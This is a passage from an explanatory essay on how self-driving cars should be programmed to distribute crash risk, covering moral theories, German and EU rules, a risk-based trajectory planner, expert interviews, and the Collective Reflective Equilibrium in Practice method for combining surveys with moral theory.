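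If an act utilitarian uses years of life as a rough measure of well-being, killing the child takes away 75 years and killing the two elderly people takes away 20, so the car should spare the child. If she only counts deaths, it should spare the two elderly people. A rule utilitarian might worry that priority for children would make elderly people afraid to cross the road, and that age estimates from cameras would sometimes be wrong. She might therefore prefer a rule that minimises deaths and ignores age.

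A Kantian objects to this arithmetic because she thinks each person has a dignity that nobody can trade against another's, so she would refuse to rank people by age. The ban on using people merely as means does not settle the matter, because the car doesn't use anyone. It could save the elderly people just as well if the child were not there, whereas in the footbridge case the large man's body stops the trolley. Kantians disagree about whether numbers matter. Some would save the larger group, while others would give each person an equal chance, perhaps by tossing a coin. Some would also want to know where the car is heading, since steering into people who were safe seems worse than failing to steer away from people in its path.

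A contractualist might say that the child has the strongest objection, because she would lose 75 years of life and each elderly person would lose at most ten. The elderly people can't add their losses together, so the car should spare the child even if there were five of them. But a contractualist might instead hold that everyone has an equally strong objection to being killed, however long they have left. The child's objection then balances that of one elderly person. Scanlon allows the second elderly person to break the tie, so the car would spare the two.

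| Theory | What matters | Whom the car spares |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Years of life | The child |
| Act utilitarianism | Number of deaths | The two elderly people |
| Kantian ethics | Equal dignity | Depends on the Kantian's view of numbers, but never on age |
| Contractualism | Each person's lost years | The child |
| Contractualism | Each person's death, counted equally | The two elderly people |

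Two people can therefore accept the same theory and still program the car differently, mainly because they disagree about whether remaining years of life count. One argument for counting them is that everyone is young once, so giving children priority could in principle benefit everybody, unlike giving priority to women or the rich. But that priority would also put people at greater risk in old age, when many are already slow to get out of the way.

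### The German rules and present law

The German ethics commission published its report in 2017, and the Moral Machine's creators compared its rules with their results. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. If a car can avoid injuring someone only by hitting a dog or a parked van, it should hit the dog or the van.

Rule 9 deals with crashes that will harm people whatever the car does. It bans distinctions by age, sex, physical or mental condition, or any other personal feature. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. A car may not, for instance, save its passengers by driving into somebody on the pavement.

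Rule 9 does not clearly settle whether the car in the running example should hit one person or two. It can be read as distinguishing a policy from a decision about particular people. A programmer who tells all cars to reduce injuries lowers everyone's risk, including that of people who later die, without knowing who they will be. A car that calculates on the spot that one particular pedestrian should die to save two others seems to sacrifice him for them. But the car would carry out the programmer's policy by making this same calculation, so the distinction will satisfy only those who think it matters when the choice is made.

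Germany put much of this into law in July 2021. Under section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal features. The Act does not settle whether the system may consider how many lives are at risk, and Paulo and colleagues describe the German regulation of such dilemmas as still ambiguous.

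The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also prohibit weighing lives by personal characteristics, as well as putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of that of people outside. As of 2026, a manufacturer that wants EU approval for such a car therefore cannot program it to favour the young, even though the public would like it to.

Other regulators have set more general standards. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations wants automated vehicles to cause no intolerable risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark. Such standards limit how much danger a car may create but do not settle how it should distribute that danger among people.

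Removing personal features from the rules doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that a program can learn from biased data to put more risk on pedestrians of a certain age, gender or health status. For example, camera software trained on few pictures of wheelchair users might recognise them too late. Regulators would have to test how cars behave around different people as well as check the written rules.

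### A car that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) shows how designers might turn principles like these into driving software. The paper's program runs continuously, not only in fatal dilemmas. At each moment it generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each path creates for every road user, and chooses one.

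The program calculates risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and the program uses this to calculate the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1. It depends on the angle of the collision, the part of the vehicle involved, and the masses and speeds of both parties. The program first works out how abruptly the collision would change the speed of road user A:

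Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The team measured harm as the probability of serious injury, which they calculated from the change in speed using a formula they fitted to American crash records. They used separate formulas for people inside a vehicle and people outside one. A 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.03.

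Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender and quality of life out of their risk estimates. This agrees with the German rules but makes the estimates less accurate. A frail pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to be seriously injured in the same collision, so the program will underestimate her risk. It treats people equally by ignoring differences such as her frailty, which she might want it to take into account.

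The program rejects any path whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no acceptable path exists. It might stay behind a cyclist, for instance, because overtaking would be too dangerous. Among acceptable paths, it balances risk against comfort and travel time. If none is acceptable, it considers only risk. The cost it assigns to risk is

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

Each w is a weight, and the other terms represent four principles:

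- J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, which a utilitarian would want to minimise.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people, so unequal paths cost more.
- J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The team took this principle from John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, and included a way to reduce its influence because it ignores probability.
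- J_R is a discount for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they have broken a traffic rule. The discount is never complete, so the car never stops caring about them.

An invented example with three people shows how the first two terms interact. Suppose the other two terms are the same for every path, and all weights are equal.

| Path | Risk to each person | Average risk | Average difference | Cost |
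|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The car takes path B, although path A has less total risk. It would take path A if equality had less than a quarter of the weight of average risk. Valuing equality for its own sake also creates a problem, because paths A and C get the same score even though C is worse for two people and better for nobody.

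The program would also give an answer in the running example. If it counts only the three pedestrians and each collision is certain to cause the greatest possible harm, the average risk is 1/3 if the car hits the child and 2/3 if it hits the elderly people. The equality and worst-off terms are the same either way, so the car hits the child unless one side bears more responsibility for the danger. Adding up people's risks in this way comes close to offsetting victims against one another, which rule 9 prohibits, though Geisslinger and colleagues cite the German code as support for balancing risks.

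The researchers tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish program that protected only its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, cyclists and pedestrians faced much less danger under the ethical program than under the selfish one, while the risk to the car itself was similar. But the total harm to other road users in the accidents that occurred was about the same under both programs, which the researchers blamed on inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The results suggest that the program shifts risk as intended, but not yet that it prevents injuries better than the selfish program.

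### Principles from reason, facts from data

Geisslinger and colleagues took their principles from existing theories and official recommendations. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want to derive principles from reason and use data only to establish the facts to which those principles apply. They argue that designers who train machines on people's values risk committing the naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring what is right solely from how things are. Even if few people are honest, for example, it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist messages, it replied with racist messages of its own.

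A designer could avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly. A defender of surveys could propose a more modest premise, for example that public opinion should settle questions on which reasonable moral theories disagree. Because that premise is itself moral, the argument's conclusion would no longer rest on facts alone, and critics would have to show that the premise is wrong.

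Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose three tests, each of which an act must pass. The generalization test starts from the idea that if certain reasons justify an act for one person, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. If C stands for the reasons and A for the act, person a may act only if

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbol ◇ₐ means that the agent a can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The test requires that she can rationally believe everyone could act on her reasons while those reasons still applied to her. Suppose she steals a watch from a shop because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone did this, the shop would install security and she could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

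The same test applies to an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did so, drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer save time. Researchers can use a survey to find out whether drivers would react this way, but the principle determines why their reaction matters.

The utility test requires an act to do at least as much good as any alternative that passes the other two tests. Public opinion can also matter here. In some places, drivers expect others to push into moving traffic from a side street, and they make room. Where drivers consider this unacceptable, pushing in may cause a crash. A self-driving car should wait for a gap in those places because pushing in is dangerous, not because the local drivers' disapproval makes it wrong.

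The autonomy test forbids acts that a person must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless the other person has consented. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows closely behind. Failing to brake would certainly kill or badly injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with nearly anything she plans to do. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but this is not certain. The car should therefore brake, regardless of opinion polls.

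This works well when only one option makes serious harm certain. It helps less in the running example, where someone dies either way, because the autonomy test as formulated seems to rule out both options, leaving the utility test with no permissible options to compare. The braking example also depends only on whether a safe outcome is possible, not on how likely it is. Even if a rear-end collision were 99% likely and the following vehicle were a full minibus, the test would still favour braking. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues would account for those probabilities.

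Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also oppose training machines on the intuitions of professional ethicists, as an earlier system called GenEth did. Ethicists disagree, and one would need independent principles to know which of them were right. (Critics reply that moral theories rest on philosophers' intuitions too.)

### Who chooses the weights

People who accept several principles still need a way to decide between them when they conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the principles equally only for their demonstration and did not claim these weights were correct. They also left the maximum acceptable risk open. They thought road users should reach a social consensus on these values and that different countries might choose differently. They planned user studies as the next step. Their design starts from moral theory but would still use public preferences to set the weights and the risk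 limit.

A designer can still use moral theory to rule out some options and identify which remaining choices are contentious. In the invented example, path B is better than path C whatever the weights, because C is riskier for everyone. The designer needs weights only to choose between A and B.

A parliament could make those choices. Unlike visitors to a website, it has to debate them in public, answer to voters and respect constitutional rights. But members of parliament also pay attention to opinion polls, so public opinion would still influence the decision indirectly. Some philosophers would give surveys an explicit role and check the results against moral theories, using a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice.

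### What the experts would do

Legislators might prefer to leave such questions to people who understand the cars. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts on autonomous vehicles, mostly from Western countries. Of these, 33 had helped develop such vehicles, ten worked in related areas such as traffic control, and three were regulators.

The interviewers presented the experts with two crashes. In one, a car comes around a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians, about whom the experts initially knew nothing. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the car must either crash into it and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then tried to change each expert's mind by altering the details, for example by adding people, changing someone's age or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the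 road.

Eight experts changed their opinions about both crashes, and 13 about neither. Six changed their minds only about the pedestrians on the bend, and two only about the boulder. Another 11 wavered without committing themselves to a new position, and six largely avoided the question. Milford and colleagues identified five kinds of reason for changing or keeping an opinion:

| What mattered | Experts who mentioned it |
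|---|---|
| The number of people harmed | 17 |
| Obeying traffic rules | 10 |
| Who was responsible for the risk | 10 |
| Whether the people were good or valuable to society | 5 |
| Protecting the car's occupants | 3 |

Experts who cared about the same thing sometimes had different reasons. Some wanted to save as many lives as possible, while others preferred to steer towards a single person because a group's movements are harder to predict. One expert refused to decide by the number of lives and compared the choice to killing a healthy person for organs that could save ten patients. Some of those who emphasised traffic rules would not let a car mount the pavement, no matter how many people were in the car. Another expert thought the idea of jaywalking was unethical because it took public space away from pedestrians.

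Eight experts said the car should not swerve away from the boulder, because the car's occupant had accepted the risks of travelling and the pedestrian had not. This agrees with the last part of rule 9. But the five who considered people's characters wanted the car to use the kind of information that German law excludes, and the view of the three who put the occupants first would be hard to reconcile with the EU's rules.

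The interviewers gave each expert different follow-up questions, so the numbers don't show which principle experts in general consider most important. The participants were also mainly engineers, and expertise in building cars doesn't make someone an authority on whom a car should hit. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence against moral theory, and a better reason not to leave the rules to whichever engineers write the software.

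The experts didn't even agree that cars should make such decisions. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *'That's just weird'*, report from the same interviews that 16 of them thought the car's decisions came from outside it, often from its designers. Some objected that a machine lacks empathy and intuition, or that every car would decide in the same way. One welcomed having to write moral principles in code because it would force people to specify them. Several preferred a machine to a human driver, but only if people could find out how it reached its decision. A published cost function partly meets that condition, although the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues still relies on a neural network to predict where a pedestrian will go.

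## The view that surveys and moral theory should correct each other

Public opinion can be prejudiced, and moral theories disagree about whom a self-driving car should hit. Some philosophers therefore want to use each to correct the other. The most developed proposal is Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, or CREP, which adapts a method philosophers use to examine their own beliefs.

### Reflective equilibrium

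John Rawls outlined the method in 1951 and later named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she has less reason to trust, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

Suppose someone believes people should never lie, but is also sure it would be right to lie to a violent man about where his wife is hiding. She adds an exception to the principle. Later she notices that she thinks a rich patient's complaint deserves a faster reply than a poor patient's. No principle she accepts supports this, so she gives up the judgment. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, her beliefs must also fit with background theories from science and philosophy, such as an account of what makes people's lives go well.

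T. M. Scanlon has called reflective equilibrium the only defensible method in ethics. But it leaves the thinker to decide which belief to give up when beliefs conflict. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) notes that wide reflective equilibrium does not provide, or claim to provide, anything close to an algorithm for moral decisions. Two people who start from different judgments can also both reach equilibrium and still disagree, so the method may not give a country the single rule it needs for its self-driving cars.

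### From one thinker to a whole public

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) adapted the method for public policy, using self-driving cars as their main example. They rejected programming cars to match the public's strongest preferences. Smaller trolley studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race or disability. Such preferences should not guide policy, however strong.

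They also rejected Harris's view that surveys are useless. Moral theories rest at least partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases, and experiments suggest that the wording of a question can sway philosophers too. Ignoring everyone else's intuitions would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In a democracy, public support for a policy is also some reason to adopt it.

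CREP differs from the usual practice of reflective equilibrium in several ways:

| | Reflective equilibrium | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | Competent judges, in practice usually professional ethicists | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public |
| Whose intuitions enter | The deliberator's own | The general public's, from surveys or citizens' juries |
| Which theories enter | Mainly those the deliberator already accepts | Several competing theories, plus guidelines and declarations |
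| What comes out | Justified judgments about cases and revised principles | A justified policy to put to the democratic process |
| Repetition | Repeated adjustment | Limited |

A thinker who follows Rawls revises her principles when they clash with judgments she is sure of. Deliberators who follow CREP leave the theories as they are and see how well the public's judgments about one technology fit each of them. They therefore mostly use theory to correct survey results, though they may give more weight to a theory that captures the public's views. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), Savulescu described a version closer to Rawls's, in which deliberators sometimes modify the theories and sometimes the intuitions. He admitted that it is not clear how they should decide which to modify.

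### Screening the answers

Researchers begin by collecting the public's preferences. Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026) add the views of experts in a later description of the method, in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*. Few people who answer a survey resemble Rawls's competent judges, who are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. The researchers therefore screen the answers. They check that preferences stay the same when the order and wording of the questions change, make sure participants understand the issue and have time to reflect, and look for a sample that represents the whole population.

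Supporters of this view also compare what people say with what they do, where possible. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. In practice, over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Some of the gap may arise because women who would never end a pregnancy are less likely to take the test. For crashes, researchers could run a small study in virtual reality and use it to adjust the results of a large survey. Some realistic experiments suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to written dilemmas indicate.

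This correction works best when a survey asks people to predict their own behaviour. It works less well for moral judgments, because people don't always do what they think is right. Young, Giubilini and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies*, asked 612 people in Singapore about research that deliberately infects volunteers with the coronavirus. While 61% agreed that such a study should take place there, only 38% would consider volunteering. This reluctance does not show that anyone's approval was insincere. Similarly, if people praise cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but buy cars that protect passengers first, their purchases show what they want for themselves, which may differ from what they think is right.

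### Testing what remains

Deliberators next compare the screened preferences with moral theories. They could choose the theories most popular with the public, which would help make the policy legitimate, or those that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the philosophers' list but would exclude theories unconnected to what the public thinks.

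A preference gains weight as more moral theories and guidelines support it. If utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists can all accept a policy for their own reasons, a government can justify it to more people. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Someone unsure which theory is right also has reason to choose the policy that most of them support. Deliberators drop a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, even if nearly everyone shares it.

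Savulescu and colleagues say they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some moral theories support a widespread preference and others reject it. A policy that followed the preference might be legitimate, but its moral justification would be weaker.

Where feasible, groups of citizens first discuss the issue. Policymakers with some training in ethics then consider the citizens' conclusions along with the survey data. They are supposed to look for coherence between the public's intuitions and the public's principles, without adding their own.

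### Numbers, age, sex and disability

Savulescu and colleagues tried the procedure on three preferences from the Moral Machine and a fourth, about disability, from other research. They used Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and a simplified version of Rawls's contractualism, which differs from Scanlon's. In the simplified version of Rawls's theory, a person chooses a rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people in the crash she will be.

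| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist behind the veil | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Rejects, on a strict reading | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports, if the age gap is large | Potentially relevant |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Drop |
| Save people without disabilities | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Depends on how severe the disability is | Inconclusive |

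The case for saving more people is the easiest to follow. When a rescuer can save either one person or five, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the rescuer saves the five. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin, giving each person a 1/2 chance. In the Intensive Care Lifeboat study, an earlier survey that one of the three had worked on, only two of 109 participants tossed a coin, and the other 107 saved the five.

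Savulescu and colleagues suggest that the size of an age difference may matter. A policy might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but call for a coin toss between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They draw on part of the Lifeboat study in which participants chose between two infants with different life expectancies. Most favoured the infant who would live much longer, but people tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was only a year, such as 40 years against 41. Because both patients were infants, these choices show how people value future years, not whether they think an old person has already had a fair share of life.

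Women live longer than men on average in most countries, so a utilitarian who counted remaining years would have a slight reason to favour women. Savulescu and colleagues treat the lives of men and women as having broadly equal expected value. That is consistent with ignoring small differences in age, but it makes the utilitarian's rejection of sex as a criterion depend on facts in a way that the Kantian's does not.

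Whether disability should count depends even more on facts. In research by one of the three, people always put non-disabled patients first, even when the disability was mild. Yet most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. Behind the veil, someone who might turn out to be either blind or sighted could reasonably prefer a coin toss, but she would not want one if she might be either conscious or permanently unconscious. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that severe disabilities are arguably relevant and that researchers need better evidence on less severe ones.

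### The child and the two elderly people

In the case of the car with failed brakes, the preference for saving more people favours the two elderly people, while the preference for saving the young favours the child. Savulescu and colleagues examined each preference separately and did not say what to do when they conflict.

Suppose again that the child would live another 75 years and each elderly person another ten. A utilitarian who counts years spares the child. Behind the veil, a person has one chance in three of being the child and two in three of being elderly. If the car spares the child, she can expect 1/3 × 75 = 25 more years. If it spares the elderly people, she can expect 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7. She therefore spares the child if she wants the most expected years, and the elderly people if she only wants the best chance of surviving the crash.

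A Kantian would refuse to consider age. The German and European rules, which deliberators would have to count among the relevant guidelines, also exclude it. The public's view of the conflict between age and numbers is largely unknown, because the Moral Machine's scenarios hardly ever set one against the other. CREP therefore has no method for resolving this case. Policymakers could still use the procedure to organise their work. They could reject a rule that considers the victims' sex, commission a survey on how many elderly people it takes to outweigh a child, and ask citizens to discuss whether remaining years should count at all.

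### Are the Moral Machine's data robust?

Savulescu and colleagues judged that the website's results probably reflect robust global preferences. They knew that visitors were self-selected and that many were men in their twenties and thirties, but the size of the sample reassured them, as did the finding that no demographic characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences.

But a larger sample does not correct for self-selection. A retired woman who seeks out a website about fatal crashes may think differently from other retired women, and recruiting thousands more like her would not reveal the difference. Agreement on the direction of a preference also does not establish how strong it is, and the running example depends on its strength.

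On framing, they pointed out that people gave similar answers to pictures and written descriptions, which rules out one effect of presentation. They concluded that the answers were "close enough" to considered judgments. That seems generous, because their own procedure also requires researchers to encourage reflection and allow ample time for it, and a website on which people click through 13 crashes in a row does little to encourage it.

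To show that people act on their stated preference for saving the young, they noted that transplant programmes sometimes consider age and that health economists' standard measures favour younger patients. But professionals designed these policies and measures, so they are weak evidence of how the public behaves. The data may be good enough to show that most people lean towards saving more lives and younger ones, but they don't meet the standard CREP sets for considered judgments.

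### Does screening assume the answer?

Researchers who discard a preference as biased need to know what counts as a bias. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* describes how the argument usually works. An experiment shows that some factor substantially influenced a judgment, and the researcher argues that judgments influenced this way are unreliable by an agreed standard, which the experiment itself cannot supply.

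For some factors the standard is uncontroversial. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree to discard answers that vary with question order, because the order has no bearing on whether a pedestrian should live. The standard is disputed for disability. Savulescu and colleagues recognise that people who see disability as a mere difference would screen out the preference for non-disabled patients as prejudice, before comparing it with any theory. Those who see it as a disadvantage would keep the preference and test it. The mild preference for letting the car stay on course is equally ambiguous, since it could be a bias towards inaction or a principled objection to steering into people who were not in danger.

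Researchers could deal with this by screening only for faults that all sides recognise and leaving the rest for open debate. They could also improve the conditions under which people answer. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* takes up a suggestion from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery, that people judge better when they hear from those in other social positions. Researchers would tell powerful groups about the needs and interests of less powerful ones. In a survey about cars, respondents could read how blind or paralysed people rate their own lives before deciding whether disability should matter. Somebody would still have to choose what they read, but respondents would decide their own answers.

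### Which theories get a vote

Counting how many theories support a preference works best if the theories are independent, but two of the three in the example, utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance, are not. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which choices behind the veil often closely matched utilitarian ones, and the Lifeboat study found no difference between the two on the scenarios it tested. When both support saving the greater number, their agreement is therefore closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

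Replacing Rawls's contractualism with Scanlon's would change some results. For instance, if the strength of a person's objection depends on the years they would lose, the car should spare the child however many elderly people would die instead. Harris offers another view, the "fair innings" argument, on which everyone has an equal claim to be saved until about the age of 70. It gives a 10-year-old priority over an 80-year-old but not over a 60-year-old.

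Savulescu's later discussion shows how a longer list of theories can also support a popular preference. In one survey, the public strongly favoured the younger of two patients even if both would live equally long after treatment, such as a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason for this preference, so he suggested that the younger patient might deserve more because she has had less of a good life. The suggestion is reasonable, but deliberators who can keep adding theories could find one to support almost any preference they like. They would do better to settle the list before seeing the survey results.

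Most changes to the list would leave the verdict on sex the same but might alter the verdict on age. CREP is therefore more dependable for ruling out preferences than for settling contested ones. Some members of the group that developed CREP also have doubts about it. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, who include Savulescu, call their earlier arguments for it "not conclusive". They also describe a regress, in which choosing a framework for moral decisions is itself a moral decision that seems to need a framework.

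### Collecting reasons as well as votes

A vote alone may not show whether a principle, a prejudice or a misunderstanding produced it, so researchers at the University of British Columbia built an online platform, N-Reasons, that also collects reasons. Participants choose yes, no or neutral and must support their choice with a reason, either their own or one adopted from another participant. They can see how many votes each reason has. The researchers wanted to approximate reflective equilibrium, with each participant choosing in light of everyone else's choices and reasons. They divided participants into groups averaging 53 members so that nobody had to read hundreds of comments.

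One question concerned a driverless train that could turn onto a side track and kill one person instead of five. Only 37% of participants wanted it to turn, compared with 90% in a well-known study with a human bystander. Many participants thought that an automated train ought to be able to stop, and some of them had voted "no" and others "neutral". The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people hold machines to stricter rules about killing, and a researcher who counted every "no" as an objection to sacrificing one person for five would have misread some of the votes.

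Other participants blamed the people on the track for being there. When a student in the group ran the ordinary trolley problem on the same platform, participants still hoped for a way out but did not blame the victims. Asked about a driverless car that accidentally killed a child, most participants blamed a human, such as the parents or the car's maker. The researchers did not endorse these judgments and warned that machines might lead people to shift responsibility onto bystanders.

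These results are tentative, since the groups were small, many participants were students, and later participants had read earlier answers. But reasons like those participants gave would make CREP's screening more precise, because policymakers could set aside votes from people who deny the dilemma and keep votes from people who object to the sacrifice.

Reasons also matter to CREP's claim to legitimacy. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026) compares the procedure with referendums. A referendum reduces opinion to a yes or a no and hides the conditions people would attach. For example, someone might agree that a reckless pedestrian should bear more risk, but not if the pedestrian is seven years old. The paper argues that CREP can produce more legitimate policies because it records such conditions and filters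 out prejudice. But a referendum counts everyone's ballot, whereas policymakers who follow CREP may discard a citizen's answer that they consider biased.

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, raises a related problem using the example of self-driving cars turning across oncoming traffic, a manoeuvre that carries little risk each time but causes injuries when a large fleet repeats it. He argues that even if everyone's preferences were fair and unbiased, it would still be an open question whether majority support is enough to justify forcing the rest to comply. CREP leaves that question to the ordinary democratic process, which receives the policy at the end.

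A framework from health policy could partly remedy this. The philosopher Norman Daniels thought that theories of justice were too general to settle disputes over scarce treatment, and that people who lose these disputes therefore need grounds to accept the decision-makers' authority. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, the framework he developed with James Sabin requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, use reasons that fair-minded people can see as relevant, and let people challenge the result. It also calls for regulation to enforce these requirements. A transport regulator using CREP could follow the same framework and publish the preferences it had screened out.

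### Citizens who deliberate

A citizens' jury or assembly gives a small group time and information and asks its members to reach a conclusion together. Their judgments should come closer to considered judgments than quick answers on a website do. Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI project, by contrast, voted on one another's statements without discussing them. The project's paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), distinguishes two schools of thought about public input, social choice theory and deliberative theory. Broadly, social choice theory studies how to combine people's votes, and deliberative theory studies how people should reason together before they vote.

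Affected people can also carry out the whole procedure themselves. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that the parties move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and technical, financial or legal facts until they find a way to share a system's benefits and risks that everyone can endorse without an unpalatable compromise. To limit self-interest, they can imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Passengers and cyclists might reach such an agreement about how much room a car should leave on a narrow road, but it is hard to imagine the elderly pedestrians and the child's parents reaching one when someone has to die.

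A small forum gives only a rough estimate of informed public opinion. If 60% of a randomly chosen jury of 30 supported a rule, the usual margin of error would put support among all similarly informed citizens between about 42% and 78%. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* argues that most forums are therefore too small to show what the public would accept after deliberating, and certainly do not amount to its consent. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia, Canada, deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new electoral system, which then failed in a referendum.

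Discussion can also make people more biased. Involve's *The impact of cognitive bias on deliberation* describes research in which people with firm opinions accepted evidence that suited their views and neglected evidence that did not. CREP allows for some of these weaknesses by using a large survey as well as a small forum. If a jury and a survey disagreed, policymakers would have to find out whether the jurors had learned something that most people don't know or had followed their most persuasive members.

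*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help deliberators by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. It also warns that fluent writing doesn't prove a model is morally reliable, and that one moderate answer can hide several groups of people with incompatible values. A jury could use a model to find objections the jurors had overlooked and still write the verdict itself.

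### CREP in medicine

CREP's developers have applied it mainly to medical questions. In *Payment in challenge studies* (2020), Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues asked how much researchers should pay volunteers whom they deliberately infect to test vaccines. They surveyed 264 members of the British public and 36 experts, then compared the answers with ethical arguments. The public thought volunteers should earn about three times the minimum wage, and the experts thought more than double. About 92% of the public agreed that payment should reflect risk, with extra compensation for actual harm, but only 28% of the experts did.

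Many research guidelines warn against paying people for risk, but Grimwade and colleagues recommended it on grounds of utility, fairness and avoiding exploitation. However, 72% of the public also agreed that large payments could impair volunteers' judgment, which is one of the worries behind the guidelines. Another team could have given that answer more weight and left the guidelines alone. The survey made the recommendation easier to defend, but the choice depended on which arguments the team found convincing. The recommendation may make little practical difference, since Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) note in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment* that payments might change only slightly for the kinds of study that ethics committees now accept.

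During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson designed a decision procedure for hospitals without enough ventilators. In the compulsory first step, doctors consider how much a ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. If ten patients have a 20% chance of surviving with treatment and ten others have an 80% chance, treating the second ten saves eight people instead of two. Later steps are optional and can include a lottery or priority for the young. Savulescu reports that they chose the first step because saving more lives was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine and seemed the least controversial. This was only a partial use of the method, because they did not try to make theory and public values cohere. The survey they used was also about cars, not the rationing of hospital equipment.

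The National University of Singapore funded a S$2 million project to develop the method from 2022 to 2026, according to NUS's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics*. A job notice that Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a larger national programme on ageing, precision medicine, pandemics and artificial intelligence, which Savulescu leads with Sumytra Menon.

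## Do surveys measure stable moral judgments?

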